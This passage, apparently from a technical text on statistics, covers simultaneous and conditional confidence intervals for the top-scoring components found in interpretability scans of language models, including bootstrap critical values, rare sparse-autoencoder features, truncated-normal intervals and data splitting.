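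How much width this saves depends on the correlations, and moderate ones save little. Suppose that a million errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Each error then consists of a shared part $W$ and a part of its own $E_j$, all independent standard normal variables:

$$Z_j = \sqrt{0.5}\,W + \sqrt{0.5}\,E_j .$$

The largest of a million values of $E_j$ is about 4.86, and it contributes 3.44 to the maximum. The shared part is within 1.96 of zero 95% of the time, so it contributes up to another 1.39. These add to 4.82, and random variation in the largest $E_j$ raises the 95th percentile to 4.87. The interval is only 11% narrower than with the Bonferroni value of 5.45, although the million candidates now require the same critical value as 45,000 independent ones. Even with a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the critical value is 3.40, well above 1.96.

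The intervals narrow more when many components are near-duplicates. If a million features formed 1,000 groups of near-identical ones, the critical value would fall to about 4.06. This narrowing is less likely for features from a sparse autoencoder. When two features are rarely active on the same prompts, ablating them changes the output on different prompts, so their errors are almost uncorrelated.

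### When the bootstrap works with more candidates than prompts

A scan of a million features on 1,000 prompts has a thousand times as many candidates as prompts. The ordinary central limit theorem assumes a fixed number of averages as the sample grows, so it does not cover this case. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2012), in *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums*, proved that the bootstrap can still give the right critical value for the largest of $m$ averages if the observations are independent. For bounded scores, it is enough that $(\log m)^7/n$ shrinks towards zero at a polynomial rate as the sample size $n$ grows. The candidates may have any pattern of correlation, but their variances must stay away from zero except in special cases.

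Later work weakened the requirement on sample size. *Beyond Gaussian Approximation* (2017) reduced the seventh power to a fifth for two kinds of bootstrap. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Central Limit Theorem and bootstrap approximations in high dimensions*, then proved that the actual error rate differs from the intended 5% by at most

$$C\left(\frac{B^2\log^5(mn)}{n}\right)^{1/4}.$$

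Here $B$ measures how extreme individual scores can be relative to their typical size, and the constant $C$ depends only on the range of the variances.

The bound shows how the error shrinks as the sample grows, but it does not guarantee the coverage of any realistic scan. With $m$ equal to a million and both $B$ and $C$ set to 1 for illustration, the bound stays above 1, and so does not constrain a probability, until there are about 28 million prompts. The bootstrap may be much more accurate than this worst-case bound suggests. *High-dimensional bootstrap and asymptotic expansion* (Koike, 2024) reviews sharper results for invertible covariance matrices. In some of these cases, the error shrinks like $\sqrt{(\log m)^3/n}$ times $\log n$, and no general bound can improve on this by more than the factor of $\log n$. As a rough guide, the number of prompts should be well above $(\log m)^3$,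 which is 333 for 1,024 heads and about 2,600 for a million features.

The choice of bootstrap weights also affects accuracy. Normal weights reproduce the variances and correlations of the scores but not their skewness, and drops may be heavily skewed if a few prompts depend on a head much more than the rest. Koike simulated skewed data with 200 observations and 400 candidates. Critical values from normal weights gave error rates visibly different from the intended rates, and weights chosen to reproduce the skewness were much more accurate. Koike's theory explains this advantage when the candidates have equal variances and limited correlation. If all pairs have the same correlation, normal weights can be better. Koike also proposes a double bootstrap, which uses a second bootstrap to correct the first and is accurate in both cases.

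The 2019 paper suggests a simpler precaution of adding a small fixed margin to the critical value. With weights that reproduce the skewness, the excess error rate is then at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log^3(mn)/n}$, apart from the factor $B$. Since the critical value for a large family is already 4 or 5, a small margin adds little to the width.

Using normal weights also treats the estimated standard deviations as exact. For 1,024 uncorrelated heads, this makes the critical value about 0.2 too low with 100 prompts and about 0.02 too low with 1,000.

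### Why permutation tests do not give intervals directly

Researchers can also calibrate the largest score by permutation. In a scan of heads, they flip a coin for each prompt and, on tails, reverse the sign of every head's drop on that prompt. They then recompute each head's standardised average, record the largest, and repeat many times. If no head has an effect and the drops are jointly symmetric around zero, every pattern of signs is equally likely, so the observed maximum exceeds the 95th percentile of the flipped maxima at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of prompts and candidates, without a normal approximation.

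The flipped data show how the averages would vary if every true effect were zero, but an interval depends on how an estimate varies around its true value, which may not be zero. Suppose one head has a mean drop of 1 nat and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across 100 prompts. Its standard error is 0.05 nats, but its sign-flipped averages have a standard deviation of 0.11 nats because flipping turns the effect itself into variation. An interval based on that spread would be more than twice as wide as necessary. If a researcher instead swaps labels between two groups of prompts, the interval can be too narrow when the smaller group has the more variable scores.

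To get intervals from such a test, the researcher has to invert it by subtracting each proposed set of true effects from the drops, repeating the test, and keeping the sets that it does not reject. This requires drops that are symmetric around their true means and a search over the effects of all the heads together.

A practical shortcut is to subtract each head's estimated mean before flipping the signs. This is the multiplier bootstrap again, with weights of +1 and −1 in place of normal ones. Unlike the permutation test, the shortcut is only approximate, but Chernozhukov and colleagues used the connection between the two to show that, for symmetric data, its coverage error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{B^2\log^3(mn)/n}$. This shrinks much faster than their general bound.

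### Circuits and regression models

The list of candidates grows much faster when researchers combine components. For single heads and pairs from a model with 1,024 heads, the Bonferroni critical value is 5.34, and including triples raises it to 6.31. For all $2.2\times10^{43}$ circuits of heads in GPT-2 small, it is 14.1, and each interval would need 52 times as many prompts to match the width of a single interval.

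The last figure depends on the normal distribution being accurate at probabilities of about $10^{-45}$, which no realistic sample can justify. The logarithm of the number of circuits is about 100, so its fifth power is about 10 billion. *Post-Selection Inference for Network Structure* addresses the same problem in social and economic networks, where the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of members. It concludes that the known bounds do not justify a bootstrap there and uses inequalities that hold without a normal approximation.

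A correction based on the number of candidates can also be larger than necessary, because many of the errors in a large family are nearly the same. The clearest results on this come from PoSI. With $p$ predictors, the errors of all $p\,2^{p-1}$ coefficients are combinations of at most $p$ independent ones. Berk and colleagues worked out how the critical value grows with $p$ for several kinds of predictors. The last column below gives the value of the leading term for 1,024 predictors.

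| Family | Growth | Leading term at $p$ = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated predictors | $\sqrt{2\log p}$ | 3.7 |
| Equally correlated predictors, worst case | $2\sqrt{2\log p}$ | 7.4 |
| One predictor almost determined by the others | $0.6363\sqrt p$ | 20.4 |
| Upper limit for any set of predictors | $0.866\sqrt p$ | 27.7 |
| Every linear combination of the predictors | $\sqrt p$ | 32.0 |

Uncorrelated predictors have the smallest critical value because they have only $p$ different targets. The third row shows how the choice of control variables can do much more damage. Berk and colleagues take one predictor of interest and $p-1$ controls that are uncorrelated with each other. Together, the controls almost determine the predictor. When the analyst leaves a control out, its random error enters the estimate. An analyst can therefore leave out exactly those controls whose errors push the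 estimate upwards. If the analyst leaves out every control whose error exceeds $t$, the standardised error of the estimate is about

$$\sqrt p\;\frac{\phi(t)}{\sqrt{1-\Phi(t)}},$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. This is largest at $t$ = 0.61, where the analyst omits the 27% of controls with the highest errors, and it then equals $0.6363\sqrt p$. All of this comes from the choice of controls alone. Searching for the ablations that best reveal one head's effect gives a researcher similar freedom, although effects in a network need not follow the regression formula.

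The upper limit of $0.866\sqrt p$ comes from treating each coefficient as a direction in $p$-dimensional space. The number of directions roughly doubles with each added predictor, and Berk and colleagues bound the critical value for any such collection by $\sqrt{1-1/2^2}$ times $\sqrt p$. They did not establish whether any actual set of predictors reaches this limit. For all the coefficients of 1,024 predictors, the ordinary Bonferroni formula gives a critical value of 37.8. Covering every linear combination of the predictors requires only 33.2, so a correction based only on the number of coefficients overstates the width needed for a family this large.

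Exact PoSI constants are hard to compute. Berk and colleagues could calculate them for up to about 20 predictors. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (Kammer, Dunkler and colleagues, 2020) notes that the constant has no general formula, so analysts approximate it by simulation, which can require too much computing to be practical when there are many predictors. With many predictors, PoSI intervals also usually take more computing than intervals conditional on selection by the lasso with a fixed penalty, according to *Valid confidence intervals for post-model-selection predictors* (Bachoc, Leeb and Pötscher, 2014).

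### Searching over every direction

Some researchers look for a direction in a layer's activity instead of choosing from a list of features. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions, as in Mistral-7B, and a researcher compares its average activity on true and false statements. Each direction's score is the difference between the two averages along it. The researcher reports the direction with the most significant difference.

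Scheffé's method gives intervals that cover the scores of all directions at once. After rescaling so that the errors in the $d$ dimensions are independent and standard normal, write them as a vector $Z$. The error along a direction $v$ of length 1 is $v^\top Z$, and it is largest when $v$ points the same way as $Z$:

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1} |v^\top Z| = \lVert Z\rVert, \qquad c_{\text{Scheffé}} = \sqrt{\chi^2_{d,\,0.95}}.$$

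Here $\chi^2_{d,\,0.95}$ is the 95th percentile of the sum of $d$ squared independent standard normal variables. For 4,096 dimensions the critical value is 65.2, 12 times the value for a million features fixed in advance. Matching the width of one uncorrected interval would take about 1,100 times as many prompts.

Even this figure assumes that the researcher knows the covariance of the activity. If the researcher estimates it from fewer observations than there are dimensions, some directions show no variation in the sample, and the most significant difference has no upper limit. Scheffé's method also applies only to scores that are linear in the direction. The drop in log-probability after removing a direction from a network is generally not linear, so intervals for it need a different argument.

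The difference between 65.2 and 5.45 shows the value of a published dictionary. A million features are a tiny subset of the possible directions in a 4,096-dimensional layer, so a researcher who fixes them before seeing the prompts avoids most of the correction.

*Post-Selection Inference for Network Structure* also examines whether better methods could make simultaneous intervals much narrower. It estimates how densely two groups of people or firms are connected when the researcher may choose the groups in any way. For $N_1+N_2$ members, its first interval has the critical value

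$$K = \sqrt{1.39\,(N_1+N_2)+2\log(2/\alpha)} .$$

This is essentially Bonferroni applied to $2^{N_1+N_2}$ choices, since 1.39 is about $2\log 2$. For 200 members it comes to 16.9. The paper proves that, under its conditions, no critical value below one-sixth of $K$ can guarantee simultaneous coverage for large networks.

The same paper's second interval bounds the largest error directly instead of multiplying each standard error by a common number. It can be much narrower when most of the variation comes from a few members. Under weaker conditions, no collection of simultaneous intervals that contain their own estimates can improve on its maximum width by more than a constant factor. The constant in the proof is only about 0.005, so the result establishes the rate of growth but leaves room for much narrower intervals. Both results concern random graphs with independent connections, so they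 do not apply directly to ablation scores, whose errors are correlated.

### Features that are active on only a few prompts

With a million candidates, each interval may miss its true value only once in 20 million repetitions. The normal approximation must therefore be accurate more than 5 standard errors from the centre, where it is least reliable. Many sparse autoencoder features are active on very few prompts, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, so most of their scores are exactly zero.

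To see how much this matters, suppose ablating a feature lowers the log-probability by the same amount whenever the feature is active. Its average score is then proportional to $K$, the number of prompts on which it is active. For a rare feature, $K$ approximately follows a Poisson distribution, with a standard error of about $\sqrt K$. The interval $K \pm 5.45\sqrt K$ is meant to contain the expected value of $K$. The last column gives the coverage for a million such features that are active independently.

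| Expected active prompts | Chance that one interval misses | Simultaneous coverage for a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,700 in a million | 0% |
| 100 | 3.7 in a million | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.14 in a million | 87% |
| 10,000 | 0.06 in a million | 94% |

When a sample is expected to contain five active prompts, it contains none 0.67% of the time. The estimate and its standard error are then both zero, so the interval has no width and misses the true value. This 0.67% is about 135,000 times the miss rate that the correction allows. With 100 active prompts expected, which many researchers would consider adequate for estimating one average, simultaneous coverage is still only 3%.

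Selection can favour features whose rare effects are missing from the sample, even if nobody would report a feature that was never active. Suppose that ablating a feature usually raises the loss by 0.005 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.005, but lowers it by almost 5 nats on one prompt in 1,000. Its average effect is zero. However, 37% of samples of 1,000 prompts include none of the exceptional prompts. In those samples, the feature has a score of 0.005 nats and an apparent standard error of only 0.00016. The score is about 32 standard errors from zero, so the feature is likely to rank near the top of the scan, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.006.

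The bootstrap cannot correct this, because it reweights the observed prompts and cannot add the missing ones. The term $B^2$ in the bound by Chernozhukov and colleagues reflects the same problem. For a feature that is active with probability $q$ and has the same effect each time, $B^2$ is about $1/q$, so the bound depends on $nq$, the expected number of active prompts, instead of $n$. For a feature that is active on one prompt in 2,000, a million prompts therefore count as only about 500 in the bound.

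Two recent extensions give only limited help with rare features. *Robust high-dimensional Gaussian and bootstrap approximations for trimmed sample means* (2024) handles extreme observations by leaving the largest and smallest values out of each average. For a rare feature, those values may come from the only prompts on which it is active. *A scale-free density bound for Gaussian maxima* (2026) allows many candidates to have very small variances, as rare features do. This helps if the researcher takes the maximum of the raw errors, but that method gives every candidate an interval of the same width, which is far too wide for those with small variances. Standardising the scores first makes the variances equal but leaves the rare features' scores just as uneven.

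When the scores are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality gives intervals that do not depend on a normal approximation. If every score lies in a range of length $R$, the half-width for $m$ candidates is

$$h = R\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

It is valid for any number of independent prompts and any distribution within the range. The log-probability drop is unbounded, so the researcher would have to cap it, which changes the quantity estimated, or use a bounded measure such as the change in the probability of the correct word.

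Hoeffding's interval does not depend on the variance. Bernstein's inequality, which *Post-Selection Inference for Network Structure* uses for its first interval, uses both the variance and the range. The next table compares half-widths for a million candidates, 10,000 prompts and scores between 0 and 1, assuming the standard deviation is known.

| Standard deviation | Normal | Bernstein | Hoeffding |
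|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.0055 | 0.0065 | 0.030 |
| 0.022 (active on 1 prompt in 2,000) | 0.0012 | 0.0020 | 0.030 |

When scores vary as much as the range permits, Hoeffding's interval is only 9% wider than the normal one. For the rare feature it is 24 times as wide, and its half-width is about 60 times the true mean of 0.0005. Bernstein's interval for the same feature is about two-thirds wider than the normal one. If the researcher has to estimate the variance from the same prompts, a version of Bernstein's inequality that allows for this gives a half-width of about 0.0056. That interval is safe but too wide to show that the feature has any effect.

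More prompts would help, but a feature active on one prompt in 2,000 needs about two million prompts to be active on 1,000 of them. The researcher could instead use another set of prompts to find the features that are active often enough, and leave the others out of the scan. The researcher could also select prompts on which the feature is active, but the score then measures the feature's average effect when active rather than its average effect over all prompts.

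## How wide intervals become when they condition on the selection

The width of a conditional interval depends on how far the winner's estimate exceeds the runner-up's, and only indirectly on the number of candidates. The interval is nearly as narrow as an ordinary one when the lead is large, but when the top two are almost tied, it can be several times as wide as a simultaneous interval that covers a million candidates. For a million independent candidates, conditional and simultaneous intervals are equally wide when the lead is about 0.41 standard errors.

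### The interval for the winner

Suppose that $m$ estimates are independent and normal, each with a standard error of 1, so that every distance below is a number of standard errors. Let $Y$ be the winner's estimate, $\theta$ its true effect and $x$ the runner-up's estimate. Now keep only the repetitions in which the same candidate wins and the other estimates take the values that the researcher observed. In these repetitions, winning means that $Y$ exceeds $x$. The other estimates carry no further information about $Y$, so $Y$ follows its original normal distribution with the part below $x$ cut off:

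$$P(Y\le y \mid Y>x)=\frac{\Phi(y-\theta)-\Phi(x-\theta)}{1-\Phi(x-\theta)} .$$

Statisticians call this a truncated normal distribution. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the researcher fixes the runner-up's estimate as well as the winner's identity because the cut-off would otherwise be random, with a distribution that depends on the other candidates' unknown effects. Fixing the estimate does not reduce coverage, because an interval that is right 95% of the time for each value of that estimate is right 95% of the time overall.

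The 95% interval contains every value of $\theta$ that would place the observed estimate $y$ in the middle 95% of this distribution. Write $\delta = y-x$ for the lead and $t = x-\theta$ for the distance from the true effect up to the runner-up. The two ends of the interval solve

$$\frac{1-\Phi(t+\delta)}{1-\Phi(t)} = 0.025 \ \text{ (lower end)}, \qquad \frac{1-\Phi(t+\delta)}{1-\Phi(t)} = 0.975 \ \text{ (upper end)} .$$

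These equations depend only on the lead, so two scans with the same lead give conditional intervals of the same width, whether they covered ten heads or a million features.

With a lead of 1, the solutions are $t = \pm 2.93$. The interval extends 2.93 either side of the runner-up's estimate, which is from 3.93 below the winner's estimate to 1.93 above it. The table gives the same calculation for other leads. Its last column is the chance of a smaller lead when a million candidates all have the same true effect.

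| Lead | Reach below the estimate | Reach above the estimate | Total width | Chance of a smaller lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.9 | 1.05 | 38.0 | 39% |
| 0.41 | 9.1 | 1.75 | 10.9 | 87% |
| 1 | 3.93 | 1.93 | 5.9 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 1.96 | 4.3 | over 99.99% |
| Very large | 1.96 | 1.96 | 3.9 | 100% |

The simultaneous interval for a million candidates extends 5.45 on each side, so it is 10.9 wide. The conditional interval is about three and a half times as wide as the simultaneous one when the lead is 0.1, and slightly more than half as wide when the lead is 1.

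In the scan of 1,024 heads, one standard error is 0.05 nats. Suppose the errors are independent, and the top head scores 0.30 nats and the runner-up 0.25. The conditional interval runs from 0.10 to 0.40 nats, and the Bonferroni interval from 0.10 to 0.50. If the runner-up had scored 0.295, the conditional interval would run from −1.55 to 0.35 nats, and the Bonferroni interval would not change.

### How often the lead is large enough

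When all the true effects are equal, the largest estimates lie close together. If the runner-up is $x$ standard errors above the common true effect, the winner's lead exceeds $\delta$ standard errors with probability $(1-\Phi(x+\delta))/(1-\Phi(x))$. Among a million estimates, the runner-up lies at about 4.65. A normal estimate exceeds 4.65 with probability 1.66 in a million and 5.06 with probability 0.21 in a million, so the lead exceeds the break-even point of about 0.41 in only 13% of samples. In the other 87%, the simultaneous interval is narrower. At the median lead of 0.14, the conditional interval is 27 standard errors wide.

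With 1,024 candidates, the simultaneous interval is 8.1 wide and the break-even lead rises to 0.60. The typical lead is also larger, because fewer estimates are near the top, so the chance that the lead falls short of the break-even value is almost the same, at 88%.

A single strong effect reverses the result. If one candidate among a million has a true effect of 6 and the rest have none, it wins by more than 0.41 in about 76% of samples, and in more than 99% if its true effect is 8. Conditioning therefore works well when one candidate clearly leads, and worst when many have similar scores, which is also when the winner's curse is greatest.

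After a near-tie, the conditional interval relies on the normal approximation even further into the tails than the simultaneous interval does. With a lead of 0.1, the conditional interval's lower end depends on the ratio of two normal probabilities 37 standard errors from the centre. An average over any realistic number of prompts can't be assumed to be normal that far out.

### Other selection rules and correlated errors

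*Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, by Lee and colleagues, extends the calculation to any selection that a list of linear inequalities describes. The datasets that satisfy such a list form a region with flat sides, a polyhedron, so this is known as the polyhedral method. Let $y$ be the vector of all the estimates, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let $v^\top\mu$ be the quantity of interest. The selection occurs when $Ay\le b$. The method separates $y$ into the estimate $v^\top y$ and a remainder $z$ that is independent of it:

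$$c=\frac{\Sigma v}{v^\top\Sigma v}, \qquad z = y - c\,(v^\top y).$$

Given the selection and the remainder, $v^\top y$ has a normal distribution with mean $v^\top\mu$ and variance $v^\top\Sigma v$, restricted to the range between

$$V^-=\max_{k:(Ac)_k<0}\frac{b_k-(Az)_k}{(Ac)_k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad V^+=\min_{k:(Ac)_k>0}\frac{b_k-(Az)_k}{(Ac)_k}.$$

Each inequality that involves the estimate limits it from above or below. The tightest lower and upper limits are $V^-$ and $V^+$, and the researcher finds the interval as before, using them as the cut-offs.

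For the best of 1,024 heads, there are 1,023 inequalities, each comparing the winner with one other head. If the errors have equal variances and a common correlation $\rho$, the cut-off is $(x-\rho y)/(1-\rho)$ and the lead in the earlier equations becomes $(y-x)/(1-\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.5, a lead of half a standard error therefore has the same effect as a lead of one standard error with independent errors. Correlation also brings the estimates closer together, so when all true effects are equal, the typical adjusted lead at this correlation is 1.41 times the typical lead with independent errors. To benefit from the adjustment, the researcher needs accurate estimates of the correlations between the winner and the heads with the closest estimates.

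The same method covers regression coefficients selected by the lasso with a fixed penalty, and selection rules that require several polyhedra to describe. It requires an exactly stated rule and a new set of inequalities for each selection procedure. Neufeld and colleagues note that deriving these inequalities takes time.

### Why the expected width is infinite

Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018) proved in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* that a truncated normal interval has infinite expected length whenever the truncation bounds the estimate from above or below. The runner-up bounds the winner's estimate from below, so the winner's interval has infinite expected length.

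The reason is easiest to see for small leads. Far below the cut-off, the normal tail falls off almost exponentially, and the width is close to

$$\frac{\log 39}{\delta} \approx \frac{3.66}{\delta}.$$

The width is proportional to $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the lead, so halving the lead doubles the width. Leads close to zero are about as likely as slightly larger ones, so averaging the width involves integrating $1/\delta$ down to zero. That integral diverges, so the average width is infinite. This holds whatever the true effects are, because even a far better candidate has some chance of nearly tying with another.

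Kivaranovic and Leeb point out that a typical interval can be narrow even though the average length is infinite. If one component is far ahead, nearly every interval is close to the ordinary one. The average is infinite because a few intervals are extremely wide. They also showed that the length exceeded by a fraction $q$ of the intervals grows in proportion to $1/q$ as $q$ shrinks. For the best of a million equal effects, that length is about $18/q$ standard errors, so one scan in a hundred gives an interval more than 1,800 standard errors wide.

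Near-ties also move the interval away from the estimate. Dzemski, Okui and Wang (2025), in *Location Characteristics of Conditional Selective Confidence Intervals via Polyhedral Methods*, studied estimates that researchers report only after a significant one-sided test. When the estimate passes the threshold by less than 0.031 standard errors, the whole interval lies below the threshold. With a threshold of 1.64, an estimate just above it can be significantly positive at the selection stage and significantly negative in the conditional analysis. The same equations apply to the largest of many estimates, with the second-largest as the threshold. Among a million equal effects, the largest estimate leads by less than 0.031 standard errors in about one scan in seven, and its interval then lies entirely below the second-largest estimate.

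For the lasso, whether the interval's expected length is infinite depends on how much the analyst conditions on. The simplest interval conditions on the selected predictors and the signs of their coefficients, and Kivaranovic and Leeb proved that its expected length is always infinite. Conditioning on the selected predictors alone leaves more information for the interval, but the analyst has to combine the truncation ranges for all possible sign patterns. In simulations with 100 observations, the expected length of this second interval was also usually infinite, except when the lasso kept almost all of the predictors or almost none.

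The polyhedral interval conditions on the runner-up's estimate, which the definition of conditional coverage does not require, but Hoff and Tokdar (2025) showed in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* that a better conditional method would mostly not avoid the problem. If an interval for the mean of the highest-scoring group has exactly 95% conditional coverage whatever the true means are, it must also have 95% coverage for almost every set of values of the losing estimates. If coverage were higher for some of these values and lower for others, the differences could not cancel out under every possible set of true means.

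They then proved that any interval with at least 95% coverage given the losing estimates has infinite expected width. If the true effect were some $\theta_0$ far below the runner-up at $x$, a winning estimate would almost always lie just above $x$, within a few times $1/(x-\theta_0)$. A 95% test of $\theta_0$ must accept most estimates in that strip, and the real estimate falls there with probability proportional to $1/(x-\theta_0)$. The expected width is the sum of these probabilities over all $\theta_0$, which is infinite.

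An interval could instead have conditional coverage that varies with the true means but is always at least 95%. For two groups with equal variances, Hoff and Tokdar showed that any such interval that shifts by the same amount as the data has infinite expected width, at least when the two true means are equal. They expect the result to hold more generally. An analyst who knew the other groups' true means could construct an interval with exact conditional coverage, and Hoff and Tokdar proved that its expected width is finite for two groups. The width becomes infinite because, without that knowledge, the interval must allow for every possible value of the unselected groups' true means.

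### Ways to avoid very wide conditional intervals

The theorem about truncated normals has an exception that matters for scans. If the researcher reports the largest effect in absolute value, and does not condition on its sign, the estimate may lie above $x$ or below $-x$. It is then unbounded in both directions, and Kivaranovic and Leeb proved that the interval has a maximum width of

$$2\,\Phi^{-1}\!\big(1-\alpha\,(1-\Phi(x))\big),$$

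where $x$ is now the runner-up's absolute value. Among a million candidates with no effect, $x$ is about 4.8, and the conditional interval is never wider than 10.7, slightly less than the simultaneous one. If the winner's estimate is 4.9, the interval runs from −0.31 to 5.95. Its width is 6.3, although the same lead gives a width of 38 if the researcher reports the largest positive effect.

When the lead is almost zero, the interval in the same example shrinks to about −0.37 to 0.37, which excludes the estimate of 4.8. Dzemski and colleagues describe the same effect after a two-sided significance test. The selection is symmetric, so if the true effect were clearly positive, a win would rarely be both positive and so narrow.

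Another remedy is to add random noise before choosing the winner. Let $U$ be normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, drawn separately for each candidate, and pick the candidate with the largest $Y+U$. Then $Y-U/\tau^2$ is independent of $Y+U$, so an ordinary interval around it is valid despite the selection. Its width is

$$3.92\,\sqrt{1+1/\tau^2}.$$

Noise with a standard deviation of half a standard error gives a width of 8.8, and noise of a full standard error gives 5.5. Neufeld and colleagues call this data thinning. A more efficient version selects on $Y+U$ but bases the interval on $Y$, conditional on the selection. *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals* (2020) proves that this interval has bounded length for any positive amount of noise, though the bound grows without limit as the noise shrinks to zero. The drawback of adding noise is that two researchers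 who analyse the same scores may report different winners.

Hybrid inference limits the width of a conditional interval by keeping it within a preliminary simultaneous interval, but the resulting interval no longer has exact conditional coverage.

### Whether a simultaneous method can always match a conditional one

Goeman and Solari argue that conditioning can never give narrower intervals than the best simultaneous method. Any conditional interval for the winner can be made part of a set of simultaneous intervals, without changing it, by giving every other candidate an interval from minus infinity to infinity. All $m$ intervals then cover their targets whenever the winner's interval does, which is at least 95% of the time. The same construction works for several reported components if their conditional intervals hold jointly.

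Goeman and Solari call this observation trivial, but it matters because a simultaneous method gives the researcher more freedom. A conditional method must keep its error rate at or below 5% in every group of datasets that lead to the same selection, whereas a simultaneous method may make more errors in some of these groups and fewer in others. It may also give results for candidates that the conditional method leaves out. Goeman and Solari give several conditions under which this freedom allows a strict improvement over the conditional method.

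In their example with a winner, they test whether the effect is zero. With 100 independent candidates, a valid conditional test divides the winner's p-value by the runner-up's and rejects if the ratio is at most 0.05. The Šidák correction instead rejects if the winner's p-value is at most 0.00051. Suppose the two smallest p-values are one in a million and one in 100,000. Both candidates almost certainly have real effects, but the ratio is 0.1, so the conditional test does not reject. In their simulation, the conditional test lost power as the number of real effects rose towards ten, and the Šidák test detected the winner more often throughout.

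None of this makes the Bonferroni or Šidák interval narrower in a particular dataset. If the other 99 p-values are close to 1, the conditional test rejects the null hypothesis for a winner with a p-value of 0.05, about 100 times the Šidák threshold. When the winner leads by 1 among a million candidates, the conditional interval has a width of 5.9 and the Bonferroni interval 10.9. The simultaneous method that matches the conditional one in every dataset is the artificial one that gives every loser an infinite interval, so it is useless to a researcher who decides to report a different component after seeing the results.

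Goeman and Solari acknowledge that they have no general method for finding improvements, and that some of theirs are small or look artificial. In several of their proofs, the added power comes from rejecting extra hypotheses at random. Many of the improved methods also lose conditional coverage, so only researchers who are content with an unconditional guarantee will find the argument persuasive. Goeman and Solari consider that guarantee good enough, and observe that people seldom criticise family-wise error control for being too lenient.

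### The case for conditioning

In a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, Bonferroni intervals missed the true value too often when the wrong candidate won. They were concerned about a government that tests several social programmes, adopts the one with the best result and then relies on that programme's interval. Hoff and Tokdar also found that both Bonferroni and hybrid intervals had low coverage for groups that rarely win.

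The appropriate guarantee can also depend on who uses the result. Hoff and Tokdar give the example of a study that reports an interval for the school with the lowest test scores in a county. The county superintendent may be satisfied if such intervals contain the true value 95% of the time on average, but the staff of that school want to know how often the interval contains the true value when the study picks their school.

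The difference is greatest when researchers publish only some results. Suppose that none of 1,024 heads has an effect, and a researcher writes a paper only if the winner's Bonferroni interval excludes zero. This happens in at most 5% of scans, as Bonferroni guarantees, but every published interval misses the true effect. An interval that conditions on winning and passing the publication threshold would still contain the true effect in 95% of published papers. The researcher has to know and state the threshold to calculate this interval.

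Supporters of conditioning also appeal to an older principle. *Inferactive data analysis* (2017) cites the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 argued for conditional tests when the aim is to learn from "the data that we have". In Cox's example, a coin toss decides whether a precise or an imprecise instrument takes a measurement. Once we know which instrument took it, the other's precision is irrelevant. *Sampling models for selective inference* (2025) reports Kuffner and Young's argument that conditioning on selection restates this tradition, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher.

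Goeman and Solari object that selection is unlike a coin toss because the identity of the winning head carries information about the heads' effects. Conditioning on the selection discards that information, whereas conditioning on a coin toss discards no information about the quantity being measured. The loss is small after a clear win and severe after a near-tie, as the widths in the table show. The principle gives a reason to want conditional coverage, but it does not show that conditional coverage is worth the extra width.

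### Splitting the data

Data splitting is the simplest conditional method. The researcher selects a component using the first part of the prompts, then computes an ordinary interval for it from the second part. This interval has 95% coverage whichever component the researcher selected, so there is no need to describe the selection rule.

With half the prompts in each part, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and the interval is 5.5 full-sample standard errors wide. The Bonferroni interval has the same width with nine candidates and is wider with ten or more. For a million candidates, it is about twice as wide as the split interval. The width of the split interval does not depend on the lead, unlike that of the full-data conditional interval. The split interval is narrower than the conditional one after a close win and wider after a clear one, and the two are equally wide at a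 lead of a little over 1.

The main drawback of using only half the prompts for selection is a poorer choice of component. Suppose that one feature among a million has a true effect of 6 standard errors, and the rest have none. If the researcher selects with all the prompts, that feature scores highest in 87% of samples. With half the prompts, the standard error is larger, so the same effect is 4.2 standard errors and the feature scores highest in 27% of samples. In the other samples, the researcher gets a valid interval for a feature with no effect.

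An unequal split reduces this disadvantage. If the researcher keeps 13% of the prompts for the interval and selects with the rest, the interval is as wide as the Bonferroni interval for a million candidates, and the selection finds the real feature in about 76% of samples. Bonferroni finds it in 87% of samples at the same width, but does not guarantee conditional coverage.

Splitting also discards any information left in the first part after the selection. Fithian and colleagues proposed data carving, which selects on the first part but estimates the effect from all the prompts, conditional on the selection. Data carving is strictly more powerful than splitting, but the researcher again has to describe the selection rule. Neufeld and colleagues also note that software for it is not readily available.

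The guarantee also requires the researcher to use only the first part of the data for selection. If the researcher finds the effect in the second part disappointing and returns to the first part for another candidate, the second part has influenced the choice. It has also done so if the researcher adds a metric or drops awkward prompts after seeing the second set of scores. This mistake is harder to make if the researcher records the choice before collecting new prompts for the second part.

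Reporting several components requires another correction, because each 95% interval has its own chance of missing the true value. A researcher who selects five heads on one half of the data can apply Bonferroni to those five on the other half, which gives a critical value of 2.58 and a width of 7.3. This is narrower than the 8.1 required to cover all 1,024 heads with the full sample. The corrected intervals remain narrower for up to 12 reported heads out of 1,024, and for up to about 430 reported features out of a million.

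Correcting full-data conditional intervals for the number of reported components may not be enough to guarantee joint coverage. Goeman and Solari examined a lasso method that conditions each interval only on the selection of its own predictor, rather than on the full set of selected predictors. In an example with two highly correlated predictors, the 90% intervals covered the truth 94% of the time when the lasso selected both, but only 39% of the time when it selected one. Each predictor's interval had the nominal 90% coverage on average over these cases, but the false coverage rate was 13% instead of 10%. Raising the level to 95% when there were two intervals to report still gave joint coverage of only 88%. To guarantee 90% joint coverage with such intervals, the analyst has to correct for every predictor that the lasso could have selected, as with a simultaneous method. Data splitting avoids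 this problem because all the intervals condition on the same event, the outcome of the first part of the data.

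## Correcting only for components that could plausibly have been selected

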